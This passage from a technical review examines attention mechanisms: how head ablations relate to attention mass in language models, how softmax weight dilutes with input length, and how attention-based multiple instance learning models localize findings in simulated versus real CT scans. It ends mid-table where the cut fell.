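Results differed for groups of layers. Khan and colleagues blocked attention from the markers to the names in four layers at a time. Over 13 such groups, the rank correlation between attention mass and the effect of blocking was 0.73. They call this result only suggestive because neighbouring groups shared two layers. In the most important region, blocking these links in four layers reduced the share of answers that followed the name from 66.9 to 16.2 per cent on a sample of 320 questions. Accuracy with the names in their original places fell only from 90.3 to 90.0 per cent.

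Single heads' attention to the names could still have mattered despite the near-zero correlation, because many heads did the same job and removing one had little effect however strongly it attended to the name. Removing any single head changed the share of name-following answers by at most 8.8 percentage points. The average lead was 7.5 points on the model's scoring scale, and only 21 heads changed it by more than one point, so most of the ranking depends on very small differences.

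The two correlations also use different interventions. Blocking links removes exactly the measured attention, while replacing a head's output removes everything the head does, including its effects on other tokens. A fairer comparison would block the links from markers to names in one head at a time.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, a 2026 study of a transformer for tables of data, gives a smaller example. Two heads in the first layer had almost equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large effect when the researchers removed it.

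On the other hand, heads with exceptionally high attention mass can be important to the model and useful for search. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected the 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose attention from the question fell most heavily on the answer. Their documents included planted sentences and real paragraphs. Disabling the selected heads hurt the model much more than disabling random heads from the same layers. They also used the selected heads to search documents of 128,000 tokens, choosing 2,048 tokens for the model to reread. These tokens contained the answer for 80.9 per cent of the questions, compared with 69.3 per cent for BM25, a standard search method based on matching words.

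This result is compatible with that of Khan and colleagues. Ma and colleagues disabled a few heads from the very top of the ranking together, so the other heads in the group could not make up for a missing one. They also used a different model and task.

### Errors in measuring the causal effect

A low correlation can also result from a faulty measurement of the causal effect. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found such an error in existing code for GPT-2. Each attention layer computes each head's output separately, then mixes the outputs. The code set part of the result to zero after this mixing, so it removed part of every head's contribution instead of one head's entire output. On a simple copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not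 overlap. In a study with this error, attention mass could seem unrelated to causal effect even if the two were closely linked.

Accuracy can also hide the effects of disabling a head. GPT-2 got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so disabling a head could not lower its accuracy. On the copying task it was 99.5 per cent accurate, and disabling a head could considerably reduce its confidence without changing any answers. Huang therefore measured the log probability of the correct answer. Khan and colleagues avoided the same problem by using the difference between two scores.

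Huang selected the five most important heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Disabling one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. But the evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak, and weaker still in a larger repeat of the experiment. A head may matter for a planted signal only because the model needs it for almost everything. Gema and colleagues tested for this in their language models and found that disabling their selected heads left arithmetic and recall of well-known facts close to normal.

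## How strong a planted signal must be

A CIFAR-SDC mosaic has nine segments, while documents in the needle-in-a-haystack tests run to 50,000 tokens. A score high enough to give the foreground segment most of the attention weight in a mosaic may give it almost none in a long document, because softmax divides by a sum over all the segments.

### How the weight falls with length

Suppose the foreground's score exceeds every other score by d, and the other m − 1 segments have equal scores. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so we can set the background scores to 0 and the foreground's to d. Its weight is then

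α = e^d / (e^d + m − 1)

With m segments, the foreground gets half the weight when e^d = m − 1, so its lead d must be log(m − 1). This is 2.1 for nine segments and 9.2 for 10,000. A weight of 0.8, the threshold in SAIF, requires a lead 1.4 larger, which is 3.5 for nine segments and 10.6 for 10,000.

| Lead d | 9 segments | 100 segments | 10,000 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
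| 4 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The foreground ranks first in every cell, so FT would be 100 per cent throughout. SAIF would change from pass to fail along the row for a lead of 4. Dilution probably also contributed to the fall in soft attention's SAIF when Vashisht and Ramaswamy increased the number of photographs from five to twenty.

Making the input ten times longer adds about 2.3 to the lead the foreground needs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same point about language models, where a long enough text overwhelms any fixed lead. For the sparse functions of the entmax family, *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the lead needed does not depend on the length, as long as the number of high-scoring segments stays fixed. With sparsemax, a lead of 1 is enough, so every weight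 in the table would be 1. However, longer real documents usually contain more near misses.

### When the background scores vary

Background segments rarely have equal scores. If their scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest of m scores is at most about √(2 log m). This is 4.3 for 10,000 segments, so a foreground segment with a higher score will usually rank first. But the exponentials of the background scores add up to about m·e^0.5, so the foreground segment needs a score of about 9.7 to get half the weight. With a score of 7, it would almost certainly rank first but get only 6 per cent of the weight.

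A network can narrow this gap by multiplying all its scores by a constant c. If θ is the foreground's score before this scaling, it gets half the weight at roughly

θ = (log m)/c + c/2

For 10,000 segments, the required θ falls from 9.7 at c = 1 to 5.6 at c = 2, and reaches its minimum of 4.3 at c = 4.3. At that point, the signal needs the same strength to rank first as to get half the weight. Scaling cannot make a weaker signal sufficient, because it also amplifies the highest background score.

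### Learning an unknown signal

So far, the network has been given the signal to look for. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) studies a network that has to learn it. Each segment starts as a list of independent random numbers. In positive inputs, the researchers add θξ to P randomly placed segments, where ξ is a hidden direction (a vector of length 1) and θ is the signal strength. Negative inputs contain only noise, so this is a MIL task. Harvey and colleagues use a similar shift to build their simulated scans.

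The model scores each segment by its dot product with a query vector q, takes the softmax-weighted sum of the segments, and passes it to a linear classifier. Barnfield and colleagues prove that, with ideal parameters and a fixed number of foreground segments, the error goes to zero as the number of segments m grows if the signal strength θ exceeds √(2 log m) by a constant factor. A linear classifier on the plain average of the segments needs θ to grow faster than √m. For 10,000 segments, √(2 log m) is about 4.3 and √m is 100. These results apply in the limit of infinitely long inputs, so they are only a rough guide at any particular length.

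Softmax's division by the sum causes the dilution, but it also makes this advantage possible. When Barnfield and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that converts each score separately, such as a sigmoid, the model again needed a signal of order √m. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion for a task in which one segment at a random position determines a number. With unlimited data, softmax attention achieves the lowest possible error, unlike linear attention. With limited data, softmax is no longer optimal but still does better than linear attention.

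To study training, Barnfield and colleagues fix the input length and let the number of examples grow in proportion to the dimension of the segments. All parameters start at zero, and training proceeds as follows:

1. The first gradient step moves the classifier's weight vector partly towards ξ. Attention is still equal, so the classifier learns from plain averages. The query doesn't move, because its gradient depends on classifier weights that were zero.
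2. The second step uses what the classifier has learned to move the query.
3. The researchers then freeze the query and train the classifier fully on fresh examples.

In long inputs, the first step gives only a faint hint. If r is the number of examples per dimension and π the share of positive inputs, their formulas give a cosine between the classifier's weights and ξ of

1/√(1 + m/(r(πθP)²))

If one foreground segment has strength 5, half the inputs are positive and r = 1, the cosine falls from 0.62 with ten segments to 0.08 with a thousand.

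After the second step, the cosine between the query and ξ has an absolute value of about 1 − C/r when r is large, where C depends on the other settings. Doubling the data therefore roughly halves the remaining misalignment. But the cosine can be negative, in which case the query gives foreground segments less weight than noise. Barnfield and colleagues derive a condition for the sign. For example, with the logistic loss and fewer than half the inputs positive, a large enough learning rate for the classifier's bias keeps the cosine positive. They also found that a poorly aligned query can make attention less accurate than plain averaging. If attention falls on the wrong segments in a benchmark, the cause may be too little data or an unsuitable learning rate.

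### The best fixed weights

Seddik (2026), in *How Does Attention Help?*, asks which attention weights are best if they depend only on position. Each of m positions holds a word vector equal to +μ or −μ plus noise, and the aim is to recover the direction of μ from the weighted sums of many inputs. A matrix R records how strongly the signs at each pair of positions agree. For a weight vector w, the effective signal-to-noise ratio is

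ρ = ‖μ‖² · (wᵀRw)/(wᵀw)

Let δ be the dimension of the word vectors divided by the size of the vocabulary. If ρ is at most δ + √δ, the main direction of variation in the data is unrelated to μ, however many inputs there are, because the word vectors contain noise that more sentences from the same vocabulary do not average away. Above this threshold, the squared cosine between the recovered direction and μ is 1 − δ/(ρ − δ)². It is zero at the threshold and rises continuously, although the paper's text describes a jump. With a limited number of inputs, there is a second threshold to pass.

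The best weights are proportional to the top eigenvector of R, the direction in which wᵀRw is largest relative to wᵀw. For example, if the first three of ten positions always share a sign and the other seven are independent, the best weights are one third on each of the first three and zero elsewhere, which gives (wᵀRw)/(wᵀw) = 3. Equal weights on all ten positions (mean pooling) give 1.6. With δ = 0.25, the length of μ must exceed 0.50 with the best weights and 0.68 with mean pooling. If the input grows to 100 positions, the threshold stays at 0.50 with the best weights but rises to 0.84 with mean pooling.

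Trained attention depends on content, so these weights are a guide to it only where the signal tends to stay in one place. If the signal's position were random, as in CIFAR-SDC, all pairs of positions would be equally correlated and equal weights would be the best fixed choice. Any improvement would have to come from weights that depend on the segments' content.

Seddik also calculates the weights of an untrained form of causal attention, in which each position can use only earlier ones. With ten positions, the first gets 38 per cent of the pooled weight and the last gets none. A signal planted near the start could therefore receive plenty of attention even from an untrained network.

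### A direction recovered from weak segments

Truong (2026), in *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models*, uses almost the same data as Barnfield and colleagues but no labels. Repeated gradient steps update a query of length 1 to increase the average squared length of the pooled vector. Truong proves that the query converges to the hidden direction or its exact opposite, assuming that the numbers of foreground and background segments both grow without limit while the signal strength θ and the softmax scale β stay bounded.

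In simulations with 500 segments of each kind and θ = 0.25, the average absolute cosine was above 0.98. At this strength, individual foreground segments are almost indistinguishable from background segments. Even a perfect query would score a foreground segment above a background segment only 57 per cent of the time, so the attention's AUROC would be 0.57. The network can still learn the direction because it combines evidence from many segments.

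Recovering the direction doesn't concentrate the attention either. With P foreground and B background segments and a correct query, the foreground's total weight approaches

e^(βθ)P / (e^(βθ)P + B)

For β = θ = 1, 500 foreground segments among 10,000 background segments would share only 12 per cent of the attention. Truong found that the query still recovered the direction with that many background segments. For nearly all the weight to reach the foreground, foreground segments would have to vastly outnumber background ones, the reverse of a needle in a haystack. (The paper's two equations for this result have the foreground and background sums swapped, but the proof makes the intention clear.)

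The proof of the main theorem also has a gap. It drops several noise terms as if they averaged to zero, but they don't, because segments whose noise happens to point along the query get more weight. The simulations support the conclusion in the settings they cover, but the general theorem still needs repair.

### When keeping only the top weights helps

A planted segment that ranks first but has little weight might do better if the network discarded the low-ranked segments. Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, study this because language models can save memory by storing fewer tokens. In their planted-token theorem, the background scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the planted token's score s satisfies

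σ√(2 log m) + log k + C ≤ s ≤ (1 − ε) log m

Here k is the number of tokens kept, and C and ε are positive constants. The lower limit puts the planted token above the background. The upper limit keeps it weak enough that its weight in the full softmax shrinks towards zero as m grows. If the network keeps only the top k tokens and rescales their weights to sum to one, the planted token's weight does not shrink to zero.

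The earlier score of 7 among 10,000 background segments falls in this range for k = 10. Full softmax gives the planted token 6 per cent of the weight, and keeping only the top ten scores raises this to about 80 per cent.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the task. Keeping the top ten gets much closer to the correct output when that output is the planted token's own vector, but full softmax is better when it is the average of the background. For a mixture of the two, the methods are equally accurate when the planted token's share of the target is halfway between the weights the two methods give it, or about 43 per cent in this example.

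The theorem assumes that the background vectors are independent of their scores and that no small group of background tokens dominates the top k. Both assumptions can fail in a trained transformer, where a distractor often scores highly because its content resembles the target. Yang and Li tested whether an estimate of the planted token's share could predict which method would be more accurate on real retrieval and aggregation tasks. They found that it could not, and the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on the trained model. They therefore present the theorem as a description of one mechanism and warn against using it as a decision rule. In a separate test, models trained with entmax had an advantage at four and eight times the training length, but the results at 16 and 32 times were inconclusive.

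Their measurements also cast doubt on this theory's assumption that noise is independent and equally strong in every direction. In the trained models they examined, the vectors effectively used only about 43 to 182 of 2,880 or 4,096 dimensions, and extreme values were more common than in a bell curve. The proofs also cover only a single attention layer, so they leave out the mixing between positions that happens in deep transformers.

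### Detectable, ranked first or dominant

Accuracy above the signal-free limit shows that a planted signal is detectable, FT tests whether attention ranks it first, and SAIF tests whether attention gives it most of the weight. Benchmark designers can confuse these three properties. Truong's weak segments are detectable together but do not stand out individually, and Yang and Li's planted token ranks first but does not get most of the weight.

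Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, observed all three diverge in a trained transformer. They trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to name which of 256 documents in its input answers a search query, then tested it with up to 10,000 documents. The relevant documents came from real search data, so the signal was annotated rather than planted. The table shows results for layer 19, where the model begins to commit to an answer.

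| Documents | Correct answers | At least one of 16 heads ranks the right document first | Right document's part of the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 98% | 0.91 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 51% | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 33% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% | 0.01 |

The last column gives the length of the vector from the right document divided by the length of the layer's whole attention output. With 5,000 documents, at least one head still ranked the right document first for a third of the queries, but the document contributed little to the output. Counting any successful head is a lenient test, because the model has no label showing which head is right. When the researchers added up the scores of all 16 heads, the right document came first for only 6 per cent of queries.

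To counter the dilution, they trained a version that multiplies the scores by s·log N, where N is the number of documents and s is a learned constant. If the right document's score exceeds a typical document's by Δ, its weight becomes roughly 1/(1 + N^(1 − sΔ)), which no longer shrinks with N once sΔ exceeds 1. With 10,000 documents, the share of correct answers rose from 0.2 per cent to about 17 per cent, but the right document's share of the attention rose only from 0.0018 to 0.019. The model could evidently answer many queries while giving the right document far less than half the attention.

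Dilution explains only part of the fall in accuracy, because the longer inputs were also harder in content. The full collection contained 24 documents designed to mislead on each query. The collection of 500 contained the 400 right answers and only 100 other documents, an average of about 0.25 misleading documents per query. The accuracy of a standard search model, which compares the query with each document separately, also fell from 95.5 to 20.2 per cent.

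### Sweeping strength and length

A benchmark that tests only one signal strength and one input length can make almost any attention method look good or bad. With nine segments and a foreground that scores 10 above the background, softmax and sparsemax both give the foreground nearly all the weight. With 10,000 segments and a foreground that scores 4 above the background, softmax gives it a weight of 0.005, while sparsemax still gives it 1. If the background scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 and the foreground scores only 2 above their mean, about 230 of the 10,000 background segments score higher than the foreground, and both methods fail.

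A signal can also be so strong that attention is unnecessary, as in the six-class dataset of Pandey and colleagues. In the data of Barnfield and colleagues, when classes are equally common and there is one foreground segment of strength 10, the best linear classifier on the plain average of the segments is about 95 per cent accurate with nine segments and 52 per cent accurate with 10,000.

Designers should vary signal strength and input length together, from settings where even an ideal model fails to settings where a plain average succeeds. The methods are most likely to differ between these extremes. At each setting, designers should report accuracy together with the foreground's rank and weight. Background added to lengthen the input should be as similar to the foreground as the existing background is. Gollapudi and colleagues did not ensure this in their search collections.

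It also matters whether researchers retrain the model at each length or test one trained model on longer inputs. Retraining shows whether the model can learn to find the signal at that length, while testing without retraining shows whether its learned scores still work. Results from short inputs are a poor substitute for testing the trained model on long ones. Yang and Li used attention at 4,000 tokens to predict how many tokens would hold a given share of the weight at 128,000, and were off by a factor of more than 1.5.

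## Simulated scans compared with real medical scans

Researchers can set the strength of a planted signal, but not the visibility of a bleed in a hospital scan. A research group at Tufts University has tested the same attention models on both simulated and real scans. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2025) introduced simulated scans in which a few neighbouring slices carry the signal. In two papers from 2026, the group made these simulated scans more like CT scans of the head and also tested the models on real scans. One change to the training did not improve standard attention on the simulated scans but greatly improved its localization on the real ones.

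### Bags of digits

Ilse and colleagues introduced the standard attention model for multiple instance learning (MIL) in 2018. A small network gives each item with feature vector h the score w·tanh(Vh), where w and V are learned. In an early test with a planted signal, they used bags of handwritten digits and labeled a bag positive if it contained a 9.

They judged the attention weights only by looking at examples. In one bag of 13 images, all the nines had high weights, and they concluded that attention worked as expected. Their measurements were of how well the model predicted the bag's label. With 50 training bags of about ten images each, attention had an AUC of 0.768, compared with 0.713 for max pooling (taking the largest value of each feature) and 0.695 for mean pooling. With 500 bags, the three methods performed about equally well, with AUCs between 0.984 and 0.986.

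Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) later scored the attention itself in *CAR-MIL*. Their bags had four possible labels, depending on whether they contained an 8, a 9, both or neither. The standard model had an AUC of 0.991 for the label and an AUPRC of 0.868 for finding the digits that supported it. These fell to 0.857 and 0.769 in a harder task, where a bag was positive if it contained two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, such as a 2 and a 3. In this task, a 2 counts as evidence only if the bag also contains a 1 or a 3, but standard attention scores each image separately.

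A model can also label bags by the wrong rule. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* used small synthetic datasets as "unit tests" for five prominent MIL models, and each model failed at least one. The models could learn to label bags positive by default until they detected a negative counterexample, much as an FCAM can label one class by elimination.

Koriakina, Sladoje and colleagues (2022), in *Oral cancer detection and interpretation*, made bags of digits resemble a medical dataset. Their real data were images of cells from 24 patients, half of whom had oral cancer, with one label per patient. They gave the digits similar colours, random rotations, blur and noise, and matched the number of images per patient. The digit 4 appeared only in positive bags, where it made up 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the images.

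Attention found the fours when they made up at least 10 per cent of a bag. In the examples that Koriakina and colleagues show, the images with the highest weights varied less in colour and orientation than those chosen by a simpler method, although neither property was related to the label. The simpler method trained a classifier on single images, each with its patient's label, and did better on average on both the digits and the real cells. An expert examined sets of the 36 highest-ranked cells per patient and found reactive or abnormal cells in 18 per cent of the sets chosen by attention and 28 per cent of those chosen by the simpler method. The simulated and real data therefore ranked the two methods in the same order, which did not always happen with CT scans.

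### One label and many slices

A CT scan is a stack of two-dimensional slices. It suits MIL because a hospital usually knows whether a scan shows a bleed, but having experts label every slice is expensive. A model can train on the scan labels alone and still produce an attention weight for each slice.

Harvey and colleagues used an image network pretrained on photographs and kept it fixed. The network turns each slice into 768 numbers independently of the other slices, so each weight in the standard attention model applies to only one slice.

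They used three public collections in which radiologists had also labelled every slice:

| Scans | Finding | Number of scans | Slices per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT | Bleeding inside the skull | 21,744 | 20–60 |
| Chest CT | Blood clots in the lungs | 7,279 | 63–1,083 |
| Abdominal CT | Injuries | 4,711 | 41–1,727 |

Harvey and colleagues used the slice labels only to score localization and to estimate the best achievable results.

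### How the simulated scans are built

The simulated scans, which Harvey and colleagues call Shifted Mean MIL, contain no pictures. Each slice is a list of 768 numbers that stands for the output of the image network. The 2026 version takes four steps:

1. Toss a coin to decide whether the scan is positive.
2. Pick the number of slices at random from 20 to 60.
3. Fill every slice with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
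4. If the scan is positive, pick a random block of 12 neighbouring slices and add 0.5 to the first number in each.

One slice gives very little information, since the first number of a random foreground slice is higher than that of a random background slice only 64 per cent of the time. Over the whole block, the shifts add up to 6, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 3.5. Harvey and colleagues made the signal this weak so that a model would have to combine evidence from several slices.

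The simulated scans match the real head scans in the range of slice counts, the average length of a run of positive slices, and the number of features, but differ in other ways. Real runs vary from 1 to 43 slices, and about 7 per cent of positive head scans have more than one run. Real bleeds are concentrated near the middle of the scan, whereas the simulated block is equally likely to start anywhere it fits. The shift of 0.5 was chosen by design rather than estimated from real scans. The simulated background is pure noise, while a real slice shows anatomy, and a slice near the top of the skull looks different from one through the middle of the brain.

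### Labels that even good models missed

The first version, from 2025, had 15 to 45 slices, a block of three and a shift of 2. Harvey and colleagues used it to test classification, not localization. Because they knew exactly how the data were generated, they could calculate the probability that a given scan was positive. This calculation, the Bayes estimator, sets the highest expected accuracy any model can achieve.

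With 10,000 training scans, max pooling, mean pooling and standard attention all had an AUROC at least 0.04 below this limit. TransMIL, a transformer that compares slices with each other, was at least 0.03 below it. Smooth attention, which blends each slice's features with those of its neighbours, came closest, at 0.014 below the limit (95 per cent interval 0.007 to 0.022). With 400 training scans and a shift of 1, it was roughly 0.1 below.

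When Harvey and colleagues set TransMIL's parameters by hand, it came close to the Bayes estimator. Training had therefore failed to find a solution that the model could represent, as in the first error mode of Pandey and colleagues. Adding a layer that combined neighbouring slices improved standard attention, so the architecture was also part of the problem.

### The best possible localization

A similar calculation gives the best possible localization. Suppose we know that a scan is positive and want the probability that slice j belongs to the block. A first number x is e^(x/2 − 1/8) times as likely in a foreground slice as in a background slice. Multiplying this ratio over the 12 slices of a possible block u gives e^(s_u/2 − 3/2), where s_u is the sum of their first numbers. All blocks are equally likely beforehand and the constant cancels, so

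P(slice j is foreground) = (sum of e^(s_u/2) over the blocks that contain j) / (sum of e^(s_u/2) over all possible blocks)

A softmax over blocks gives each block a weight, and a slice's probability is the sum of the weights of the blocks that contain it. Ranking slices by this probability gives an average AUROC of 0.884. A block with no foreground slices has a higher sum than the true block about 11 per cent of the time, and a block that is off by one or two slices shares most of its numbers with the true block.

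Standard attention scores each slice separately, so the best it can do is rank slices by their first number. This gives an AUROC of about 0.64, well below the ceiling of 0.884. In practice it reached 0.546, so most of the gap comes from the model's design.

### A baseline that ignores the image

Harvey and colleagues compared the models with a rule that doesn't use the scan's image content. In a scan of S slices, the rule gives slice j a weight proportional to a normal curve centred on S/2 with a standard deviation of 1, so the middle slice always gets the most attention.

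Such a rule can perform better than chance on the simulated scans, even though the block's position is random, because a block of 12 slices has to fit inside the scan and so is more likely to include middle slices than end slices. In a scan of 20 slices, the block can start anywhere from slice 1 to slice 9. All nine possible blocks cover slices 9 to 12, but only one includes slice 1. In a scan of 60 slices, any slice from 12 to 49 has a 24 per cent chance of being in the block, compared with 2 per cent for slice 1.

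The rule's expected AUROC, calculated by counting all possible blocks, is 0.86 for 20 slices and 0.60 for 60. Its reported average over all lengths was 0.689, higher than standard attention could reach even with ideal parameters.

On real scans, anatomy also helps the rule. In *Multiple Instance Learning with Absolute Position Information*, Krishnamoorthy and Wiens describe tasks in which the important items are in similar positions in every bag, as the heart is in a similar place in every chest X-ray.

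### Pushing attention towards a bell shape

The success of the centred rule led Harvey and colleagues to develop Normal Guidance, which encourages attention to form a bell curve but lets the curve move. At each training step, it treats the attention weights as probabilities and calculates the mean and variance of the slice position. It then builds a normal curve r with the same mean and variance, and adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

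loss = classification loss + λ · Σ r_j log(r_j / α_j)

The penalty is large where the curve is high but the attention is low. Harvey and colleagues set λ to 1 and applied the penalty to both positive and negative scans.

Before training, attention is spread almost evenly, so the first curve is a wide bell around the middle of the scan. In a scan of 40 slices, its centre is 20.5 and its standard deviation is about 11.5. Normal Guidance therefore starts close to the centred rule, and the classification loss can then move or narrow the bell.

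A single bell curve is a poor fit for a scan with two separate injuries. If attention is split equally between slices 10 and 30, the curve peaks at slice 20, which may show no injury. Harvey and colleagues give each of the eight attention heads in TransMIL's final layer its own bell curve, a method they call Multi-Head Normal Guidance.

### The same models on simulated and real scans

The table gives the localization AUROC on positive test scans, averaged over three random splits for the CT data and three random datasets for the simulated scans.

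| Method | Simulated | Head | Chest | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred rule | 0.689 | 0.850 | 0.780 | 0.573 |
| Standard attention | 0.546 | 0.736 | 0.558 | 0.526 |
| … with smoothing | 0.693 | 0.831 | 0.688 | 0.564 |
| … with Normal Guidance | 0.541 | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.663 |
| TransMIL | 0.593 | 0.792 | 0.585 | 0.579 |
| … with smoothing | 0.592 | 0.823 | 0.654 | 0.582 |
| … with Multi-Head Normal Guidance | 0.706 | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.634 |
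| Ceiling | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.717 |

The centred rule beats standard attention everywhere. On chest scans it scores 0.780, while no model without Normal Guidance exceeds 0.69. On the abdominal scans, both versions of TransMIL without guidance score higher than the centred rule, although Harvey and colleagues say the rule outperforms existing MIL there too. The differences are less than 0.01, much smaller than the variation between splits.

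Normal Guidance works better than smoothing on all three kinds of real scan but worse on the simulated scans. On the simulated scans, smoothing raises standard attention's score from 0.546 to 0.693, while Normal Guidance leaves it almost unchanged at 0.541. Normal Guidance raises the score from 0.736 to 0.871 on head scans and from 0.558 to 0.866 on chest scans. A researcher who had tried both methods only on the simulated scans would have kept smoothing and dropped Normal Guidance.

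Guidance raises TransMIL's score on the simulated data from 0.593 to 0.706. However, TransMIL's results on those data have a standard deviation of 0.131, so three datasets are too few to be confident about this gain.

The ceilings in the last row have different meanings. The simulated ceiling is exact. For the CT ceiling, Harvey and colleagues trained a classifier with the slice labels, using a window of neighbouring slices and the same fixed image network. A better image network could exceed this ceiling, and Multi-Head Normal Guidance already does on another measure, with an AUPRC of 0.535 on chest scans compared with 0.528 for the ceiling.

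### Why Normal Guidance helps only on real scans

Harvey and colleagues did not investigate this reversal, so any explanation has to be inferred from the design of the data and the models. The most likely explanation is that a slice's position can be identified from its image only in real scans.

Standard attention does not receive slice numbers, so to form a bell around the middle, it has to identify middle slices from their content. This is easy in a head scan, because the slices at either end show little or no brain. When Harvey and colleagues estimated the best possible classification, they found that if they averaged all slices of the negative scans but only the marked slices of the positive ones, a network could separate the two groups by the dark slices at the ends. In a simulated scan, however, a background slice near the edge has exactly the same distribution as one in the middle.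 The penalty can favour more weight in the middle, but the model cannot tell which slices are there.

The TransMIL results fit this explanation. TransMIL, the model that seemed to improve, combines neighbouring slices in order, so it could learn where the edges are even in the simulated scans. A direct test would be to give each simulated slice one extra feature that encodes its position. If the explanation is right, Normal Guidance should then help standard attention.

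On the chest data, standard attention scored only 0.558, almost as low as on the simulated scans, but Normal Guidance still raised the score to 0.866. This counts against another possibility, that Normal Guidance only refines attention that is already roughly right and that the simulated signal is too weak to produce such attention.

A third possibility is that real findings are more central, so any push towards the middle helps more. This probably explains part of the gain on head scans, where the centred rule already scores 0.850. It explains less of the gain on chest and abdominal scans, where Normal Guidance beats the centred rule by about 0.09.

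If position is the explanation, the gains on real scans should be interpreted cautiously. If clots are most common at one level of the chest, a model could learn to attend to that level in every scan and score well without finding the clot in any of them. The centred rule does not exclude this possibility, because the most common level may not be the exact middle. A stronger baseline would weight each level by how often it is positive in the training scans. Harvey and colleagues plotted these frequencies but did not score them as a baseline.

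### Classification without learned attention

Better localization barely changed the classification of whole scans. The table shows the AUROC for this task. For the CT scans, the last row comes from a classifier that averages only the slices marked by experts and, in each negative scan, a similar selection of slices. For the simulated scans, it comes from the Bayes estimator.

| Method | Simulated | Head | Chest | Abdomen |
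|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.752 | 0.920 | 0.669 | 0.625 |
| Standard attention | 0.751 | 0.919 | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| … with Normal Guidance | 0.751 | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.651 |
| TransMIL | 0.763 | 0.925 | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Ceiling | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

Mean pooling weights every slice equally, so it does not localize anything, but it classifies head scans as well as standard attention does. Even using the experts' slice labels raises the AUROC by only 0.007. Finding the bleed therefore barely lowers the classification loss, as with the mosaics whose classes remained distinguishable in an equal blend. The abdominal ceiling leaves more room for improvement, but Harvey and colleagues suspect that it is too high, because some scans do not fully cover every organ and the classifier may have exploited this.

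The simulated scans are similar. An ideal classifier that sees only the average of all slices would rank a positive scan above a negative one of the same length 83 per cent of the time with 20 slices and 71 per cent with 60. The reported 0.752 is about what would be expected from these figures, so mean pooling extracts nearly all the information an average can provide.

In their benchmark of brain scans, Harvey and colleagues found that mean pooling matched or beat the newer MIL models and three-dimensional networks on four of six tasks with moderate amounts of data. On the large set of head scans, mean pooling took 21 minutes to train, compared with 42 minutes for standard attention and over nine hours for TransMIL.

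They tentatively suggest that mean pooling works when the evidence is spread over many slices, as in Alzheimer's disease, and less well when it is concentrated in a few. Their results support this only in part. Small, symptomless strokes, often less than a centimetre across, are the most concentrated finding they studied. In the set of 800 MRI scans, mean pooling and the best attention model both had an AUROC of 0.610 for these strokes. In a set of 10,000, mean pooling had 0.666 and the best attention model 0.669. Attention did better on white matter disease, by 0.052 in the smaller set and 0.026 in the larger one.

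### Localization and reliance on the marked slices

Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that Normal Guidance makes attention agree better with expert labels but does not ensure that the highlighted slices cause the prediction. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found that this distinction mattered in a related experiment. They trained a network to identify three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices, with and without a penalty that made its heatmaps respond consistently when the image was flipped or cropped.

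The penalty increased the share of heatmaps whose brightest point lay inside the tumour from 27.2 to 36.0 per cent. Tests that altered the image gave mixed results. When the researchers restored the highest-ranked pixels first, the network's average confidence rose from 0.73 to 0.78, which is an improvement. When they removed those pixels first, average confidence rose from 0.36 to 0.41, which is worse. A third measure stayed at 0.57. The experiment used one dataset, one network and one random seed, and its heatmaps were not attention weights, so it does not show that Normal Guidance has the same problem.

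In a CT scan that shows a bleed, researchers could replace the slices the model attends to most with slices from the same level of a healthy scan. If the model relied on the bleed in those slices, its predicted probability of a bleed should fall sharply. If it only attended to the level where bleeds usually appear, the probability should fall only slightly whenever the bleed was elsewhere.

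## What results on planted data say about real data

Results on simulated CT scans gave little reason to adopt the training method that helped most on real ones. The mosaic task's designers also ran two tests on real photographs and texts in which people had marked the relevant parts.

Pandey and colleagues used a captioning model that divides a photograph into 196 patches and computes a new attention vector for each word it generates. The model learned from the photographs and captions in COCO, which also has boxes around 80 kinds of object. The researchers matched each kind of object to a few words by hand, using "man", "girl" and "guy", for example, for the boxes around people. Whenever the model generated one of these words, they compared its attention with the corresponding box. The match was clearly better than chance, with an average cosine of 0.43 for the model's top 20 patches and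 0.24 for 20 random ones.

However, the test doesn't show that the model wrote "dog" because of the patches inside the box. After "a man walking his", "dog" is a likely next word whatever the picture shows, and a lead or a park in the picture could also suggest it.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy repeated their comparison of training losses on COCO and on HateXplain, a collection of texts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. HateXplain also records which words justify each label, and the researchers used the total attention on those words as the focus score. One version of the model gave each word its own vector, while in the other a small transformer first mixed information between the words.

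| Dataset | Measure | Soft | Hard | Hybrid | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
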